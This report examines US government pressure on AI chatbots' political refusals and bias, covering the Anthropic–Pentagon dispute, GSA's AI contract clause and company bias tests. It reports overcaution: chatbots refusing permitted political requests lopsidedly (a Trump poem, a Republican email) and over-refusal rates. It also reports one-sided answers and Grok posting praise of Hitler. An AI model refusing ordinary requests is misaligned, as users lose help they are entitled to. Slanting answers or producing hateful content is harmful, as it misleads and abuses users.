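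That fear is reasonable for some refusals, since a model that refuses to answer a health agency's questions might also refuse a military planner's. It applies poorly to the two restrictions that Anthropic would not drop, because a contract clause can't make software stop working. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon could still decide not to rely on a supplier with such terms, but it could then choose another supplier without a finding of national security risk.

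On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the two decisions leave Anthropic shut out of military contracts but free of the wider bans.

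### Three versions of clause 552.239-7001

A week after Trump's post, the dispute over use restrictions spread to civilian purchasing. On 6 March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies buy through, published a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). It gave the government a license to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, presents the Anthropic dispute as background to the draft. The clause's heading is dated February 2026, so GSA may have begun writing it before that dispute peaked.

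This draft was the only one of the government's texts to address refusals directly, but its ban would have affected deliberate safety rules most and largely missed the over-refusals that started the campaign. The draft doesn't define "discretionary policies". On a plain reading, the phrase covers anything a vendor chooses to forbid when no law requires it to, including a safety rule against helping to make a nerve agent. It doesn't cover unintended refusals. If OpenAI's staff were right that nobody had written a rule against praising Trump, then ChatGPT's refusal to do so in 2023 did not come from a policy. The draft also said that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so they would have had to remove filters and lines in a system prompt but could have kept any refusal the model had learned in training.

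The March draft was also stricter about neutrality than the executive order. It named DEI again and left out the order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can easily see. Another paragraph required vendors to warn the government within seven days if a change weakened a model's "safety guardrails". That requirement seems inconsistent with a ban on enforcing the policies behind those guardrails.

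GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and the final text at the end of September. The main terms changed as follows:

| | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals under a vendor's policies | Barred | Ban dropped | Ban not restored |
| Neutrality | Both principles, with DEI named | Principles and ban on partisan judgments kept | Most of the wording gone |
| Suspending a model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
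| Vendor's bill for removing a model | "Reasonable" costs | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the order |

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the June version narrowed the "any lawful Government purpose" license and gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license but still wanted a clearer scope, a phased start and relief for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other civil-liberties organizations jointly urged GSA to delete the "unbiased AI" requirements as ill-defined.

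Much of this worked. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and that several objected to the term "unbiased AI principles". The term is mostly gone from the October text, as is the ban on partisan judgments. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and admit uncertainty. Nvidia had argued that duties should depend on who handles the government's data, not who made the model, and subcontractors now have to comply only if they handle that data. Developers of open-weight models got less than PSC wanted, because the relief from passing on foreign-control rules covers only models whose code and data are published along with their weights. GSA also did not phase in the clause, which took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers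 could use it sooner.

In return, the government kept the power to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. The word "unsolicited" is a sensible limit. The test would catch Gemini volunteering that the media had long favored white people, but not an essay an official had requested in defense of diversity programs. A bare refusal contains no ideological content, so a model that declined every political question would pass that part of the test. The clause doesn't define a failing result, but GSA hardly needs a definition because it may now suspend a model at any time.

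The final text is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can use immediately and replace later through formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it overrides any conflicting terms of service. M-26-04 still requires contracts to address both principles, so an agency buying through GSA may have to add its own neutrality terms.

### The Pentagon's purchasing memo

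The Pentagon supplied such terms three weeks after GSA removed most of them. On 20 October, John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, sent buyers across the armed forces a memo stating that compliance with the executive order and M-26-04 is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates attached to the memo. One helps the office that needs the model choose which disclosures to demand, another lists the documents bidders should send, and the third provides contract language. Buyers can adapt all three to the risk of each purchase.

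A company selling the same model to two departments could therefore have to meet the full neutrality principle in one contract and little more than a duty of accuracy in the other. The Pentagon's memo still relies on vendors' documents, so Hickok's objection still applies. Neither Harper nor Will mentions any vendor that the government has penalized under the principles.

### America.gov and the 2020 election

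Three weeks before the Pentagon's memo, the government's own chatbot refused to answer a political question. Trump launched the chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal information and services. When asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely says he won, it replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". Democrats gleefully shared the answer. On 30 September it replied to the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

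Nobody has established why the answer changed. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. A new line in the system prompt or a new filter could have changed the answer overnight, and either seems more likely than retraining, but that doesn't show who asked for the change or why. The reason may have been a general instruction to stay out of politics or an order to stop contradicting the president. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on another subject that day, saying official data did not support his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, so any attempt to protect him from correction was incomplete.

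In its second election answer, the chatbot refused to give a fact it had supplied a day earlier, and calling the question "political commentary" doesn't make it less factual. Still, the refusal would be hard to call a breach of the order, since it appears to treat both parties alike. The system prompt might show what happened. M-26-04 lets an agency demand the prompt from a vendor but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

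## What AI companies changed in their rules on refusals, and what tests show

OpenAI had written rules for political answers more than a year before Trump signed the executive order. In May 2024, it published its first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the spec's default behaviors.

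OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec on 12 February 2025 treated refusing to discuss politics as a fault in itself. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) said that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model isn't causing significant harm. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quoted the document as saying that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". Models should also "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", a rule that OpenAI cited again in later research. The 2023 refusal to write a poem praising Trump would break these rules, whether or not anyone intended it. The rules are also stricter in one respect than the executive order, which allows a model to decline every political question because that treats both parties alike.

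OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a technical reason for the change: more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Objectivity remains a strong default. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user would like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

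Anthropic set out its policy in November 2025 in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Under the policy, Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. It should also describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. The policy applies to Anthropic's own platforms, and businesses that build on Claude can configure the model differently.

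The same post lists character traits that Anthropic has trained into its models since early 2024. In one, which fits awkwardly with the policy, Claude says that it does not "generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". A persuasive essay on gun control is arguably such rhetoric, but it also makes the best case for a viewpoint, as the policy requires. Anthropic calls the traits experimental and revises them regularly. Its test counts declining to write the essay as a refusal, which suggests that the newer policy takes priority.

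A Google spokesperson said the company had built Gemini not to take any political side, Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. Musk has promoted xAI's Grok as "truth-seeking" and anti-"woke".

### The safety refusals that stayed

The looser rules did not change the main safety refusals. In its February 2025 announcement, OpenAI kept its bans on giving detailed bomb-making instructions and violating people's privacy. It also said that one section of the document was meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse, so refusing for any other reason would be a mistake. Mowshowitz found the "red line" principles unchanged in the 2026 revision, though he disliked its reduced emphasis on preventing physical harm. OpenAI also added limits on what models do when they act on a user's behalf. A model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden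 step, and it must treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation.

Anthropic kept its rules against election abuse and tested them more rigorously. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent. Using both kinds of request is a good design because a model that refused everything would fail half the test. Anthropic also tested for the first time whether models could run an influence campaign on their own, and its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were on.

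A conservative might object that "misinformation" is itself a political label. Anthropic has asked outside groups to help review how its models treat free expression. One of them is The Future of Free Speech, whose writers criticized Missouri's letters.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published by OpenAI on 9 October 2025, describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The questions range from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. For example, the neutral question about the border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

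Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer on five axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing a political request without a valid reason under the Model Spec

OpenAI's final bias score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Political refusals were rare. Bias appeared mostly in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

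The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that OpenAI is mostly measuring sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. That explanation fits the second axis well, but sycophancy alone should shift answers equally in both political directions, and OpenAI found unequal shifts.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure understates the rate of bias in political answers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude touch on politics or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, OpenAI's estimate still implies bias in fewer than one political answer in 500.

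Anthropic's November 2025 test compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's would score badly on even-handedness. Refusals are scored separately.

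Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness, at 97 percent, followed by Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94. GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 only 66. Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.1, 3 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. The comparison was not quite fair to GPT-5, because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that includes instructions on political even-handedness and ran GPT-5 with no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledged that such prompts can appreciably change the result.

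### Models grading models

Both companies used their own models as graders. A grader trained on much the same text as the model it is grading may share its biases, and if both treat a liberal framing as neutral, the test will not detect it.

To check whether Claude favored its own answers when grading for even-handedness, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. The two models agreed 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. This is decent evidence that Claude wasn't simply favoring itself, but the models could also agree because they share blind spots.

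The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it, while Claude marked such pairs down. Claude's grading seems better, since such an answer is close to a polite refusal, but the disagreement means that Llama 4's low score depends partly on the choice of grader.

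By 14 October 2026, three newer Claude models had each scored 99 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's testing, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is largely machine-run, could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used this time or which model had graded the answers. It wrote 36 pairs of its own, and models from other companies judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That result is consistent with a rate of 99 percent, but also with one in the 80s.

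In the site's more striking result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbor in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. The sample is small, and the site had singled out this pair for repeated testing. Still, this is the same kind of lopsided refusal as with the Trump poem more than three years earlier.

### What Grok's loosening cost

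Grok 4 almost never refuses, which looks like a success for the campaign, but in July 2025 xAI had to remove posts in which Grok praised Hitler. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* blames Grok's antisemitic statements on xAI's deliberate neglect of safety guidelines, combined with users on X who prompted the chatbot to make them. This explanation comes from outside xAI, but it is plausible, because users try to provoke every chatbot and a trained refusal or a filter usually stops them.

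If The Decoder is right, xAI mistakenly treated limits on hateful content as political refusals. It didn't need to do this to be fair to both parties, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored within two points of Grok 4 on even-handedness while refusing 3 percent of requests. Anthropic's test could not have revealed the problem, because it compares help for opposite political views and includes no attempts to provoke abusive responses.

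### Neutral questions get a different result

The company tests mostly measure how a model treats users who have already taken a side. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth tested how models answer users who haven't. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). For 18 of the questions, raters saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven companies.

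OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, which raters could not distinguish from neutral. xAI's models had the second strongest. Because people rated the answers, the objection to models grading models doesn't apply. However, the study measures perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the bias raters saw and increased their trust in the answers.

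In June 2026, Schaul and colleagues at The Washington Post adapted the study's questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's model, which AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* identifies as GPT-5.5, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in one answer. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in the rest. Gemini presented both sides more than 90 percent of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

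OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. Thirty words is very little, but Gemini fit both sides into that limit, so the limit can't fully explain one-sided answers. The Post also reached the models through a developer connection with its own system prompt, so its results may not match what ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude see.

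On the death penalty, for example, a model can do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's. Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay in favor of keeping it, another asks for one against, and the model writes both at the same length and with equally good evidence. Anthropic's grader would rate the pair even-handed and record no refusals. A third user then asks whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. In the Stanford study, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that question by recommending abolition, on the grounds that it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning. A model that did the same on every topic could score 100 percent for even-handedness and refuse nothing, while still giving every undecided user the left's argument.

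Real models come close to this, so the distinction matters. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent on Anthropic's test in April 2026, and two months later Opus 4.8 gave left-only answers to 43 percent of the Post's questions. Opinion questions are one of several categories in Anthropic's test.

Undecided users are also the most exposed to a slanted default. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about those contests, so they have less information to weigh against a one-sided answer.

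Always presenting both sides also has drawbacks. Gemini gave both sides even when the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, called neutrality "not a panacea" because some facts or principles should matter more than how slanted an answer seems.

### Whether politics caused the changes

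The dates rule out the simplest story, in which Trump's order forced companies to rewrite their rules.

| Date | Companies | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises a default ChatGPT "as neutral as possible" | Critics share ChatGPT's refusal to praise Trump |
| Early 2024 | Anthropic begins training even-handed traits | Gemini's image failure |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's first Model Spec makes objectivity a default | |
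| January–March 2025 | OpenAI declares no idea off limits; Anthropic starts reporting bias assessments for new models | Trump takes office; Jordan writes to 16 companies |
| July 2025 | xAI removes Grok's posts praising Hitler | Trump signs the order |
| October–November 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic publish their tests | Sacks has accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology |
| December 2025 | | The budget office suggests paired prompts to agencies |
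| October 2026 | OpenAI revises its Model Spec; Anthropic reports 99 percent | GSA's clause drops most of the neutrality wording |

Both companies had adopted objectivity or even-handedness as a goal before Trump won the 2024 election, so his executive order can't have been the origin of these policies. Politics may still have influenced them, because conservatives were already complaining in 2023, the year Altman made his promise. The order can't explain much of GPT-5's improvement either, because most of the model's training must have been over when Trump signed the order, about two weeks before OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

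The February 2025 revision is harder to judge. It appeared three weeks after the inauguration, and its language of "intellectual freedom" would have pleased the new administration. OpenAI said it had drawn on outside feedback and pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which suggests the work began before the inauguration, though possibly after the election.

Users' annoyance explains the breadth of that revision better than politics does. OpenAI promised to let people "explore, debate, and create" without arbitrary restrictions, which covers many topics Republicans had not complained about. If OpenAI had been worried only about Washington, it could have changed its answers about Trump and kept the goldfish refusals.

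Companies competing for users also had a commercial reason to make their models more neutral, whoever was president. Participants in the Stanford study said they were more likely to use a model that answered neutrally. Google's models were already the least slanted in that study, which was published two months before the order, and Google had its own reason to change after the Gemini embarrassment of 2024.

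Politics probably had more effect on what the companies published. OpenAI and Anthropic both released detailed bias tests within four months of the order, and Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement alongside the order and Sacks's accusations. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* describes AI companies as "on the defensive" against charges of anti-conservative bias. A good score would also help a company sell to the government. Anthropic may in turn have influenced the government, since it had been using paired prompts since February 2025, ten months before the budget office suggested them to agencies. Anthropic was also willing to lose military contracts over two use restrictions, which makes it unlikely that it quietly obeyed the government on everything else.

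Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the best outside test of the models, gave seven chatbots the kind of quiz that places people on a partisan scale. It found that all but one had "not evolved significantly in response to shifting Washington politics". The exception was Grok, whose owner had helped start the campaign. The results are evidence against a political effect on the models' slant more than on their refusals, because a quiz can miss changes in how often a model refuses.
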